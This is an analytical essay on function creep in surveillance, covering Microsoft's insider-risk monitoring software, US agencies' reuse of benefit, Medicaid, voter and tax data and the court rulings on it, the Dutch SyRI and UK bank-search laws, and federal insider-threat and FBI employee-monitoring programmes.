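Employers could also train their own classifier with 50 samples of the kind of text they wanted to find. Christl infers from the software's features that it would be quite easy to look for workplace organising in this way, but the study doesn't establish that any employer has done so. A 2020 Amazon job advertisement is separate evidence that at least one large employer had the motive. Amazon wanted an intelligence analyst to work on subjects that included "labor organizing threats against the company". After Christl drew attention to the advertisement on Twitter, Amazon replaced it with a version that left out the most problematic phrases.

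Public criticism in 2022 also led Microsoft to stop rolling out a classifier for "leavers". This was a small case of what Marx calls surveillance constriction, and its effect was limited because employers could still build a substitute.

### What Microsoft's product can do in 2026

Microsoft now offers twelve policy templates for insider risk. They cover theft by departing staff, data leaks, breaches of security rules, misuse of patient records, risky web browsing and, most recently, the use of AI.

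According to Microsoft, the product starts scoring an employee's activity under a policy only after a triggering event, such as a resignation, or after somebody adds the employee manually. An employer can weaken this limit by applying a policy to the whole workforce, so that a triggering event starts scoring for any employee. The activity logs exist whether or not an employee is being scored.

A poor performance review, a demotion or a performance improvement plan (a formal warning with targets to meet) can trigger the templates aimed at "risky users". The HR system supplies these records, which Microsoft has called "disgruntlement indicators". A message can also be the trigger if a classifier labels it threatening, harassing or discriminatory, and nobody has to check that label before the scoring begins. Microsoft reasons that stress at work makes some people behave in ways they normally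 wouldn't, though it acknowledges that most don't respond maliciously. When a bad review is the trigger, the software starts monitoring that employee's files, but the review doesn't cause an alert by itself.

The most intrusive feature records the screen. Microsoft leaves it off by default, and a separate approver must agree before the employer can record anyone. The recording can then cover everything the person does or only the minutes around a particular event, such as copying a file to a USB stick. Microsoft presents continuous recording as a way to catch activity that has not yet reached the threshold for an alert. Employers can exclude personal email from the recordings, and they choose whether to tell the employee. The system deletes clips after 120 days, but investigators can download them first.

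The triage agent, which became generally available at the end of 2025, sorts alerts into "needs attention" and "less urgent". Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* argues that reviewing every alert by hand leads to fatigue and missed threats. Microsoft says the agent uses information about both the activity and the person, including how many active cases the person has. Someone under investigation can therefore move up the queue before anyone has decided whether the first suspicion was justified. In March, Microsoft (2026) announced an upgrade that also takes into account the person's role, last working day and earlier alerts. Customers have to switch the agent on, and it doesn't analyse everything. During the preview, it could read files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, but not emails.

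Employers can also monitor employees' use of AI. The "Risky AI usage" template covers visits to AI websites, as well as sensitive information in prompts to Microsoft's Copilot assistants and in the replies. In May 2026, Microsoft began letting analysts read these exchanges when the software links them to a risk indicator, and the feature is on by default (Microsoft, 2026). The security argument is sound, since an employee can paste a customer database into a chatbot in seconds. But people also ask chatbots things they would not put in an email to a colleague, such as whether something their employer is doing is legal.

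Another new template monitors AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Microsoft (2026) compares them to "human insiders" who process data at machine speed. The comparison is useful because an agent with broad access could leak a lot of data before anyone noticed. Microsoft applies the policy automatically to agents on two of its platforms, though customers can delete it (Microsoft, 2026). Because agents usually act on somebody's instructions, investigating an agent may also reveal what an employee asked it to do.

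### From a bad review to an open case

Suppose Anna works in the payroll department of a firm with 2,000 employees. The firm has applied the "data leaks by risky users" template to all staff and connected its HR system. It has left pseudonyms on and turned on the triage agent.

On Monday Anna's manager gives her a poor review, which the manager and the HR department can see. The HR system notifies the insider-risk software that she received a poor review, and the software starts to score what she does with files. No investigator has seen anything yet, and nothing in the workflow requires the firm to tell Anna.

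On Thursday she downloads 60 payroll files and copies them to her personal cloud storage so she can finish a report at home. This takes her score over the threshold an administrator set, and the system raises an alert. In the ordinary list, an analyst sees the activity, its severity and a pseudonym such as AnonIS8-988. In the triage agent's dashboard, the same analyst sees Anna's real name, her role and any earlier alerts.

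An investigator can now look inside the files without opening a case. The Microsoft employee MSlotwinski (2026) announced this preview function for April 2026 in *Introducing a faster, more intelligent, end-to-end insider risk investigation experience* and presented it as a way to identify false positives early. It could help Anna, because an investigator who sees that the files are blank forms can dismiss the alert within a minute. But it also means that somebody may read her documents because of an alert alone.

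But these files contain salaries, so the investigator opens a case. The emails collected in it also expose what Anna's correspondents wrote. To record her screen, an administrator needs the agreement of an approver, perhaps from the legal department. Investigators can then watch the clips.

If the investigator transfers the case to eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for gathering evidence, the legal team sees Anna's real name. An auditor can check what the others did in the system. Anna's manager sees none of this unless the firm gives the manager access or someone shares the findings.

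If Anna had received a good review, this policy would not have scored the same 60 files. A more general policy might have scored them, but the firm would have had to set one up.

### How far the safeguards go

Microsoft's safeguards protect employees from nosy colleagues better than from their employer. For example, pseudonyms, which are on by default, make it harder for an analyst to go easy on a friend or pursue a rival. But an administrator can turn them off for everyone, including people with past alerts, by changing one setting.

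The list of exceptions has also grown. In 2024, Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management* listed certain exports that would show real names. Microsoft has since added to the list the triage agent's dashboard and names that appear in files or their metadata, such as the author field. The metadata may have shown names all along, but the dashboard is a new exception that exists because Microsoft added AI.

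Pseudonyms matter even less when an investigation starts with a person instead of an alert. Microsoft lets investigators run a report on a selected user's risky activity over a chosen period, even if no policy covers that user. This is reasonable when a colleague has reported a theft, but it would also suit an executive who wanted to know what a troublesome employee had been doing.

Role-based access lets someone review alerts without being able to read files or change policies. eGroup's *Purview Insider Risk Management*, a guide from a Microsoft partner, lists separate roles for administrators, investigators, auditors and approvers, as well as one role that can configure and view everything. Christl found that Microsoft recommended this combined role as the easiest way to get started for organisations that don't need separate permissions. A small firm might reasonably choose it, but doing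 so removes the separation between roles.

The audit log records what these people do, but it is a weak safeguard if management reviews it itself. Christl argues that the auditors should be independent of management or represent the employees. Screen recording has a similar weakness because the two people who must approve it may report to the same executive.

The employer also decides whom to monitor. Microsoft suggests closer inspection of "priority users" and gives senior executives and IT administrators as examples. An employer that followed this advice would not be exempting its leaders, which is a warning sign of power concentration. But nothing requires an employer to follow it, and only the firm's own settings would show whether it did.

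Microsoft influences these choices. When Christl examined Purview, a dashboard awarded up to 12 points towards a "compliance score" for setting up insider-risk monitoring and up to 9 for scanning communications. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* suggests adding users when a policy that covers only a few people isn't scoring any activity. Itelio's *Microsoft Purview* reports that in mid-2026 Microsoft added a panel, on by default, that looks for gaps in a customer's coverage and recommends new policies. Such gaps can be real, and Microsoft also warns that too many high-severity alerts make the serious ones harder to spot, but the scoring and recommendations mostly favour more monitoring, as the theory about vendors' motives predicts.

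Some organisations do keep the protections. Texas A&M's set-up guide, *Monitoring & Investigation*, tells administrators to turn pseudonyms on. It also lists "performance issues" among the HR events to use as signals.

### Where the purposes merge

Microsoft's product can combine a manager's opinion of someone's work, a classifier's rating of their language and a record of the websites they visited into a risk score. These start as separate matters for HR, the compliance department and IT, but the score uses them all as reasons to treat the person as a security risk.

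Microsoft uses performance data to help decide whom to watch, but none of its twelve templates scores how hard anyone works. Forcepoint's product did score effort, with a "decreased productivity" model that judged performance from security logs. Its reports could show how much time a named employee had spent on email, websites and programs over three months. Forcepoint's web filter also listed worker organisations' sites under "productivity loss", together with games and shopping. Teramind, a smaller American vendor, openly sells one system that can record keystrokes and screens, detect insider threats and identify "low-performing employees".

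Christl calls the expansion from cybersecurity to insider threats and then to company rules in general a typical example of function creep. On Koops's definition, that is true of the industry over time but not of every product. A system that its maker openly sells for five purposes hasn't undergone function creep, though an employer's use of it might. A manual can show how little effort that change would take, though not that it has happened. For example, an employer using Teramind would already have both the recordings and the rankings.

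Worker safety is another justification that could lead to this. *Monitoring Employees’ Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools*, a University of Melbourne report by Ballot Jones, examines products that employers buy to keep people safe. Guardian tracks drivers' eyes for signs of fatigue. SmartCap, a cap for construction workers, measures brain activity for the same reason and also records location. Intenseye analyses existing security-camera footage for hazards and unsafe movements. Ballot Jones argues that such tools carry a real risk of function creep, because hardly anyone objects to safety and the data would be easy to reuse. For example, location records that can help rescuers after an accident can also show a manager how long a worker spent away from the job.

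The report relies on public sources such as vendors' websites, and Ballot Jones concedes that function creep in these tools is likely to be hard to establish. The report shows an opportunity for misuse but documents no case of it. Two of its examples, the brain-sensing headsets Muse and Neurable, fit the argument poorly because their stated goal is already better productivity, so an employer that used them for that would not be changing their purpose.

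Readi predicts fatigue from a worker's shift schedule, basic personal details and sometimes a sleep survey. Its maker, Fatigue Science, built it using data from more than five million periods of sleep and considers it almost as effective as the company's wearable device. If that is right, an employer interested only in safety could often do without body measurements, and one that insisted on them should have to explain why. Some risk would remain because a manager could still use Readi's predictions to decide who gets fewer shifts.

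## Government orders and court records: anti-fraud data put to other uses

Unlike software manuals, government documents sometimes record an actual change in what data is used for. Officials publish their orders, and when sued, they have to explain, often under oath, what they did with people's records. In the United States, lawsuits have produced a detailed account of how agencies have used, or tried to use, benefit, health, Social Security and tax records for immigration enforcement and voter checks since 2025.

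Very little of this involved AI. The agencies mostly matched names and numbers across files, which computers could already do fifty years ago.

### How Congress responded to computer matching

In the 1960s, a proposed federal data centre would have combined many agencies' records, probably by Social Security number. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the public outcry and hearings that followed, and finally the Privacy Act of 1974. Under that Act, a federal agency may not give a person's records to another agency without the person's consent unless an exception applies. One exception is for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must first publish each new routine use and let the public comment.

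Agencies interpreted "compatible" broadly. In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began Project Match, which compared welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find government employees drawing benefits. The Civil Service Commission's top lawyer objected that the government had not collected payroll data to look for welfare abuse. The commission released the data anyway and treated the disclosure as a routine use. Other agencies soon ran similar matches.

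Congress regulated record matching in 1988 instead of banning it. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act requires a written agreement before agencies match records for benefit programmes. Before an agency cuts off a payment because of a match, it must verify the information, notify the person and allow time for a reply, so that people can explain innocent contradictions between records.

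Congress added that nothing in the 1988 Act authorises a "national data bank" that merges different agencies' records on individuals. But this provision does not ban one, so an agency that finds permission in another law can argue that it may go ahead. The government has since made that kind of argument about voter checks.

### Two orders against fraud

President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, in March 2025. Its purpose clause lists two aims for data sharing: eliminating "bureaucratic duplication and inefficiency" and enhancing "the Government's ability to detect overpayments and fraud". The fraud aim sets some limit on what officials may do with the data, but the efficiency aim sets hardly any, since merging almost any two databases could save agencies effort.

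The order requires agency heads to open all their unclassified records to officials whom they or the president choose. Those officials may use the access to pursue "Administration priorities" related to waste, fraud and abuse. The order defines none of these terms. A later paragraph requires "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from every state programme that receives federal money, including data that outside companies hold, and it omits the wording about waste, fraud and abuse. The states could argue that the purpose clause still limits this paragraph, and the government could dispute that.

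The order does not say how long the designated officials may keep the records, or whether they may pass them to an agency with a different job. It gave agency heads 30 days to withdraw or change guidance that hindered sharing, but it does not require anyone to log who viewed which records. Agencies must still follow the law, so the effective limits come from older statutes, and most of the lawsuits have been about those statutes.

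Executive Order 14395, the White House's *Establishing the Task Force To Eliminate Fraud* (2026), covers a narrower subject, fraud in federal benefit programmes, but gives much broader reasons why it matters. Trump writes that lax immigration policy admits people who are likely to rely on welfare, and that officials who provide the welfare gain political support. He adds that some migrants vote illegally. The order gives no figures for these claims. Because it treats benefit fraud, immigration and voting as parts of one problem, a record about one can seem relevant to the others.

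One of the task force's duties is to promote data sharing between "benefit-providing agencies and law enforcement agencies". This is part of a strategy against benefit fraud, but the clause doesn't require the agency that receives a record to be investigating fraud. The task force works under the president's "direct supervision and control". The vice president chairs it, and its senior adviser is Stephen Miller, a leading architect of Trump's immigration policy.

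Neither order mentions AI. The second directs the task force to consider using contractors to detect fraud, and contractors may well offer AI, but an agency could comply fully with both orders using ordinary database queries.

### Proven fraud and the charge of pretext

The government could cite serious fraud. Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota non-profit, was at the centre of a scheme that stole nearly $250 million meant for children's meals. Participants opened fake meal sites and claimed payment for millions of meals that nobody had served. A federal jury convicted the group's founder, Aimee Bock, in March 2025.

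Trump also complains in the second order that some states let applicants certify their own eligibility and refuse to send the federal government the data it would need to check their claims. He has a point, since the federal government pays for much of these programmes and an auditor who sees only one state's records can't tell whether somebody is also claiming in another.

But the thieves in the Feeding Our Future case claimed to be feeding children, so a list of food-stamp recipients would have done little to expose them. An inspector who visited the sites, or a program that compared the meals claimed with the number of children living nearby, would have been more likely to catch them. The task force's instruction to examine providers and retailers fits this case much better than its instructions about individual applicants.

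In the order, Trump also lists Minnesota's food-stamp error rate, nearly 9 percent of about $866 million a year, under "staggering fraud and waste". This example is weaker because the rate measures improper payments, which include honest mistakes and payments that were too low.

Government Executive's *Trump's anti-fraud task force poised to scrutinize benefits programs* (2026) reports that fraud experts had long wanted better coordination, but some people worried that fraud was a pretext for political goals, including immigration enforcement. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy, called the campaign "effectively a war on blue state safety nets". All six states Trump singled out in the order had Democratic governors. Trump had also fired nearly 20 inspectors general, the officials who look for fraud inside federal agencies.

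None of this proves that fighting fraud was a pretext. A president can sincerely want both to stop fraud and to deport more people, and Minnesota does have a fraud problem. How agencies use the data is better evidence than anyone's motives. The charge of pretext would look weak if agencies requested only the data a fraud check needs and used it only for that purpose.

### Food stamps

States collect the names, addresses and household finances of food-stamp applicants to decide who qualifies and for how much. The programme, officially called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), helps about 42 million people buy groceries. In 2025 the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees it, cited the first of Trump's orders and demanded these records from every state. StateScoop reported that the department wanted them for a database of recipients to protect the programme's integrity.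 The government argued in court that it needed the information to stamp out fraud and waste, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *A judge says she'll rule that the US still cannot force states*.

Many states suspected that the food-stamp records would end up with immigration officers. In October 2025 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, stopped the department from punishing states that refused to hand them over. She relied partly on the administration's stated intention to use the data for purposes unrelated to benefits, according to *AG Campbell Secures Second Order Blocking Trump Administration From Cutting Off SNAP*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Massachusetts was one of the states that sued, so its account is partisan, but a stated intention is much stronger evidence of a planned use than a suspicion is. The rulings don't establish that immigration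 officers received any of the records.

The department then proposed new rules for protecting the data and again threatened to withhold money. California alone stood to lose up to $338 million a quarter. Chesney blocked the department again on 26 February 2026. JURIST's *US federal court blocks SNAP funding cuts over states' refusal* explains that the food-stamp law requires the state and the department to agree on security rules before the state hands over any data, and they had not agreed. Chesney also found that the proposed rules would probably let the department pass the data to bodies that the law excludes. The department, in turn, accused the states of using the negotiations as a pretext to avoid complying.

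The department has since pursued separate lawsuits for the records of Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. In August 2026 a federal judge in California declined to stop them, according to *States, D.C. Can't Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge held that each case belonged in the state concerned, which leaves open who will win.

The 21 states and the District of Columbia that fought this case left thousands of pages of filings. Other states had already turned over their data, the Associated Press reported in 2025, and a judge in Washington declined to halt the collection when privacy groups and food-stamp recipients sued. States that send their files when asked leave much less public documentation. Court records therefore make resistance look more common than it is, and they contain little about what happened to the data of people in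 the states that complied.

The legal argument was about who could hold the records. It did not involve AI, and it would have been the same if the department had planned to check the records by hand.

### Medicaid

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, collects personal details to decide who is covered and to pay for their care. The government had explicitly told enrollees that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*. In 2025, health officials began sharing that information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people.

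According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Is ICE undermining patient privacy by using Medicaid data* (2026), federal officials reasoned that addresses and contact details help identify people who are in the country unlawfully and might be receiving benefits. This reasoning combines a fraud check with immigration enforcement, but the data are better suited to immigration enforcement. An up-to-date address helps an officer find someone but rarely shows whether a claim was false. A Medicaid record also does not prove that someone without legal status committed fraud, because hospitals can lawfully bill the programme for emergency treatment of such patients.

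Twenty states sued, and in August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of their residents' Medicaid data with ICE, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025) reports. In late December he partly lifted the block, ruling that health officials could give ICE six kinds of information from January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants' Medicaid data* lists these as citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. Chhabria considered this sharing "clearly authorized by law".

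The judge kept the block on all other information. The government's policy allowed ICE to receive such information case by case, and Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) quotes his complaint that officials had not explained why a narrower policy "would not suffice". In September 2026, he clarified that ICE could not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

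A judge has found this function creep mostly lawful. In Chhabria's preliminary view, the government could legally share patients' addresses, even though doing so broke an assurance it had given them. People who signed up because of that assurance could not withdraw the addresses they had already given. The software again only looked people up.

### SAVE: from benefit checks to voter rolls

In 1986 Congress told the federal government to build a system for states to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. That system, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), now belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). States have also used it to check voters since 2005. For most of that period, officials had to look people up one at a time by immigration number. Most citizens born in the United States have no such number, so they were largely outside the system.

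In March 2025, five days after the first anti-fraud order, Trump signed an order on elections. It directed DHS to give states free access to systems that could identify ineligible voters. The stated reason was again to prevent cheating, this time by voters. Two months later, DHS linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole lists of voters.

A state official now fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE compares these with Social Security records and retrieves a citizenship code. If the code shows that the voter is a citizen, the search ends. If it suggests that the voter is not a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems, and an analyst reviews cases that remain unresolved. If there is no immigration number, SAVE returns a request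 for more information, and the state is supposed to contact the voter for proof of citizenship. The process follows fixed rules, and no step learns from data or estimates how likely a person is to be cheating.

The system's weak point is outdated data. Immigrants who become citizens don't have to tell the Social Security Administration until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so its records may still list them as noncitizens. DHS staff knew this, and in internal reviews from July and September 2025 they warned of false results and described the modified system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. DHS published the required notice only at the end of October, five months after the launch and after the League of Women Voters had sued.

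By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about 1 in 2,300, as potential non-citizens, according to the government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). In Texas, it flagged 2,724 of 18 million, or about 1 in 6,600. These figures suggest that very few non-citizens register and that the system wrongly flags only a small share of citizens. But most of the citizens it wrongly flags are naturalised. News From The States reports that a quarter of the people SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. At least three citizens who gave evidence temporarily lost their registration. The government had not published an overall error rate.

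The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) makes a substantial case for the new SAVE system. A 1996 law requires DHS to answer when a state asks about a person's citizenship, "notwithstanding any other provision" that would restrict sharing the information. Five states had sued because the old SAVE could not answer most of their questions, while the new one could handle more than a million requests a day. According to the government, SAVE reports only whether it can confirm citizenship, never that someone is not a citizen, and the state decides what to do next. Several state election officials told Swenson (2026) or her colleagues at the Associated Press that the changes had made SAVE more useful.

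Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected the legal argument on 22 June 2026, ruling that the new system violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and set the system aside. DHS switched off the new features, but a judge in Florida then ordered it to restore some of them for four states under an earlier settlement. An appeals panel voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling. The dissenting judge thought the system was probably lawful.

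On 25 September the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), suspended the ruling until the appeals are over. The majority reasoned that the ruling was preventing the government from helping states with individual checks before the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens who might lose their registration. The suspension lets DHS use the system again, but it isn't a final decision on whether DHS broke the law.

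SAVE's purpose has changed several times, and each change has made the next easier. It first covered immigrants who applied for benefits, then voters whose immigration numbers the states knew, and then nearly everyone with a Social Security number. In another order, from March 2026, Trump told agencies to use SAVE and other records to compile lists of adult citizens in every state. The slow early growth fits Koops's definition of function creep, a change too gradual for people to notice, but the 2025 change doesn't, because DHS itself called it an overhaul.

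### The tax-data agreement

The tax case is the best documented of these disputes, but its official justification was immigration enforcement. Nobody presented it as an anti-fraud programme, so it is not an example of one being put to other uses. In April 2025 the treasury and homeland security secretaries signed an agreement that let ICE ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of people it was investigating for immigration crimes. Hussein (2026), in *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE 'approximately 42,695 times'*, reports that the acting head of the IRS resigned over the deal. The case shows what can happen when one agency asks another for records on a very large scale.

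Federal law keeps tax information confidential even from most of the government. One exception allows the IRS to help with a criminal investigation unrelated to tax, but its conditions suit cases with a named suspect. The investigating agency must supply the person's name and address, and the information may go only to staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains how the IRS processed a file from ICE listing about 1.28 million people. For most of the matches, a program checked whether the name and Social Security number from ICE agreed with a name and taxpayer number in IRS records. It did not compare addresses. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could be a postal code, so an entry could pass the check even if the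 address read "Unknown Address". The IRS matched 47,289 people, about 3.7 percent of the list, and sent their last known addresses to a single ICE employee.

A taxpayers' organisation, a small-business association and two unions sued the IRS in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In November 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred the IRS from sharing more data unless it strictly followed the conditions. The government had argued that an officer who began with "a high-level view of agency data" could still meet the requirement of direct personal involvement. If courts accepted this, an exception meant for individual suspects would let an agency search a whole population for suspects. In February 2026, a judge in Massachusetts also barred ICE and DHS from using the addresses they already had.

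A few days later, the IRS's chief risk officer, Dottie Romo, admitted under oath that the agency had mistakenly given ICE addresses in response to incomplete requests. The Treasury had told DHS about the problem in January and asked for help disposing of the data, according to *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (Schilling and Slowey, 2026). The public learned of the error because the government had to inform the judges in three lawsuits, and might not have learned of it otherwise.

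Romo estimated that the faulty requests concerned less than 5 percent of the 47,289 people, or fewer than about 2,400. That estimate covered only requests with a visibly defective address. On 26 February, Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times". She counted everyone whom the IRS had matched by taxpayer number, because it had released all of their addresses without first checking that ICE had supplied an address.

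Two rulings from the same appeals court in Washington seem to contradict each other. On 24 February 2026, in a case brought by an immigrants' organisation, three judges refused to block the agreement. They held that the law allows the IRS to release an address in response to a proper request, and that the agreement merely restated existing duties. On 8 September, in the Center for Taxpayer Rights case, another panel upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order. It held that the IRS's actual procedure was probably illegal because it neither required ICE to supply an address nor limited the results to people working directly on a case.

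The rulings are compatible because the first was about the written agreement and the second was about what the IRS did. A written promise to follow the law can be valid even if the program meant to carry it out doesn't meet the conditions. This is a good reason for auditors to inspect the procedure as well as the contract.

FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the September judges criticised the automatic review of huge numbers of records without individual checks, and warned officials that wilful disclosure can bring civil and criminal penalties. The review used a simple matching rule. A better AI model would not have fixed the problem, but one more line of code to reject "Unknown Address" would have prevented part of it.

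The litigation continues, and the government has asked the federal appeals court in Boston to lift the Massachusetts order, arguing that the law permits the disclosures and that the challengers had no right to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). The rulings do not include the number of people ICE had located or arrested using the addresses before the courts intervened.

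### Dutch and British limits

The American judges mostly asked whether an agency had permission to share data, while a Dutch court considered what the government did with the data once it had them. The case concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), which let public bodies pool records on subjects such as work, benefits, tax, housing and debt. Software applied a risk model to the pooled data and reported people the model rated as likely to be committing fraud. SyRI was closer to AI analysis than anything in the American cases because it was meant to estimate risk, not just to find records that disagreed.

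In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. They objected that the government would not reveal the model or its risk indicators and didn't have to tell people that the system had flagged them. The government said SyRI used a fairly simple decision tree and no self-learning software, but the judges could not check this. They also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

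The Hague court ruled against SyRI because nobody outside the government could examine it, not because of function creep. SyRI looked for the kinds of fraud and abuse that its law named, but that limit on its purpose was not enough to make it lawful. The judges did not measure how often SyRI was wrong, which would take an audit.

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 restricts the data more tightly. The Department for Work and Pensions can require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify. One sign would be savings above £16,000, the usual limit for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. The bank does the search and returns only limited details, which may not include a list of what the person bought. Civil liberties groups such as Big Brother Watch still objected, with some reason,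 that banks would have to examine the accounts of millions of people who were not suspected of anything.

The Act doesn't depend on AI, since a bank can run these checks with a simple comparison. Ministers have said that an official will decide what to do about a match, and an independent reviewer must report to Parliament on the power each year. The Act also limits the purpose of the bank searches to finding incorrect benefit payments. Executive Order 14243, by contrast, requires only that the officials who receive the data be pursuing priorities "related to" waste, fraud and abuse, and it sets no separate limit on the demand for state records.

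These limits will last only as long as they have political support. Ministers can extend the British searches to more benefits by regulation, which takes much less parliamentary time than a new Act. If they do, the regulations and the reviewer's reports should at least make each extension visible.

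## Case reports: the search for leakers and disloyal staff

The lawsuits over benefit and tax data forced officials to explain themselves to judges, but employers who monitor their own staff seldom have to do so. Outsiders learn about this monitoring from budget requests, leaked training manuals, emails that agencies release under freedom of information law, and employees who talk to reporters anonymously.

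This evidence varies so much in strength that each case needs a grade. A case is documented if official papers or the organisation's own statements establish it. Other cases may rest on accounts from named people, whom others can question, or from anonymous sources that readers can't assess. An unproven claim, such as a criminal charge before trial, is graded as alleged.

In some cases monitoring only expanded to more people, devices or files, while in others its purpose also widened. The wider purpose is the change that matters for function creep.

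### Executive Order 13587 and its spread

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, downloaded hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network and sent them to WikiLeaks, which published secret material. According to the White House, a government committee formed after the leak proposed new rules for classified networks. President Obama adopted them in October 2011 through *Executive Order 13587* (2011).

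The order applied to every agency that operated or could access classified networks, and to everyone who used those networks, including contractors. Each agency had to put a senior official in charge of protecting classified information, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance every year. A task force led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence would write minimum standards for the whole executive branch and check whether agencies met them.

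The order forbids the programmes to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But it gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so an employee whose lawful complaint led to a search would have to rely on some other law.

The order also leaves the meaning of "insider threat" open, since it tells the task force to deal with such threats "including" leaks of classified information. The government's National Insider Threat Policy of November 2012 directed agency heads to give programme staff access to "all relevant databases and files", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* (2013). The government made the policy public about eight months later, after two McClatchy newspaper reporters had obtained a copy.

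*Obama's crackdown views leaks as aiding enemies of U.S.* (Taylor and Landay, 2013) reported that the programme covered the Peace Corps, the Social Security Administration and the departments of Education and Agriculture. The order openly extended to agencies outside national security if they could access classified networks, so their inclusion widened the programme's reach but was not function creep.

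The documents that Taylor and Landay reviewed are better evidence of a wider purpose. The Army ordered its personnel to report unauthorised disclosures of unclassified information, including details about facilities and staff. A training manual at the Department of Education listed stress, divorce and "frustrations with co-workers or the organization" among the experiences that might turn a trusted user into a threat. A Defense Department pamphlet included working outside normal hours among the behaviours to report. The documents don't show how often anyone acted on any of this.

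Two anonymous senior Pentagon officials disagreed about the likely effect. One thought that noticing money problems or declining work could let managers help people before they turned to violence or espionage. The other feared that supervisors would use the profiles of "disgruntled employees" to pursue legitimate whistleblowers. This official said whistleblower laws deal with retaliation, so they don't stop a manager from profiling someone beforehand.

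Ilana Greenstein, a former CIA officer, described a similar experience under her own name. She said that after she complained through internal channels about mismanagement in Baghdad, security officials began to scrutinise her. The CIA later demanded her personal computers, and when she got them back, the book she had been writing was gone. The CIA declined to comment. Intelligence agencies had looked for security risks among their staff long before the 2011 order, so her experience may have had nothing to do with it.

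The early results were poor. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, used a thumb drive to take the documents he gave to newspapers, although the programme severely restricted such drives on classified networks. Older cases also showed the limits of monitoring. Before an army major killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, federal authorities had been monitoring his emails to an extremist cleric. Jonathan Pollard, a navy analyst who spied for Israel, had failed polygraph tests, but a co-worker exposed him after seeing him leave with classified documents. Failures like these become public more easily than successes, so they can't establish how often monitoring works.

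### The FBI's plan to monitor all employee activity

In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the FBI (2026) asked Congress for $11.4 million to run a user activity monitoring system that captures and analyses "all employee activity". A behaviour analytics module would look for unusual and risky conduct on every device the bureau manages. The FBI wanted to spot risky employees early instead of reacting to leaks.

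The FBI asked for another $7 million for digital watermarks, which hide a marker in emails and other common files so that investigators can trace a leaked copy to an employee or group of employees. The FBI doesn't describe its method, but one possibility is to shift some lines of text very slightly. If software could either shift or leave each of 16 lines, it could produce 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different versions of a page, more than enough for each of the 37,702 staff positions in the request. If a newspaper published a photograph of someone's screen, the pattern would identify whose copy it was, though a reporter could defeat this method by retyping the text.

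The supplier appears to be Everfox, formerly Forcepoint's government business. According to an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, the FBI awarded it a five-year, $7 million contract in December 2025. Forcepoint once offered a model for detecting whistleblowers, but the budget request doesn't list the models the FBI uses. The $11.4 million for a single year is more than the whole contract because it also covers hosting, storage and specialist staff. It comes to about $300 per position, which is small compared with a salary.

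The programme is broader than its legal justification. The FBI writes that Executive Order 13587 requires it to protect "all FBI networks" with monitoring. The order does call for "user audits and monitoring", but it covers classified information and never mentions unclassified networks. The watermarks are also for both classified and unclassified networks.

The FBI has good reasons to monitor unclassified computers. An agent might use an ordinary email account to arrange a sale of secrets, and an unclassified file might contain a witness's address. The bureau may also have other legal authority for this monitoring. But if it relies on an order about classified information to justify recording everything its employees do, it avoids having to give a separate justification for monitoring unclassified computers.

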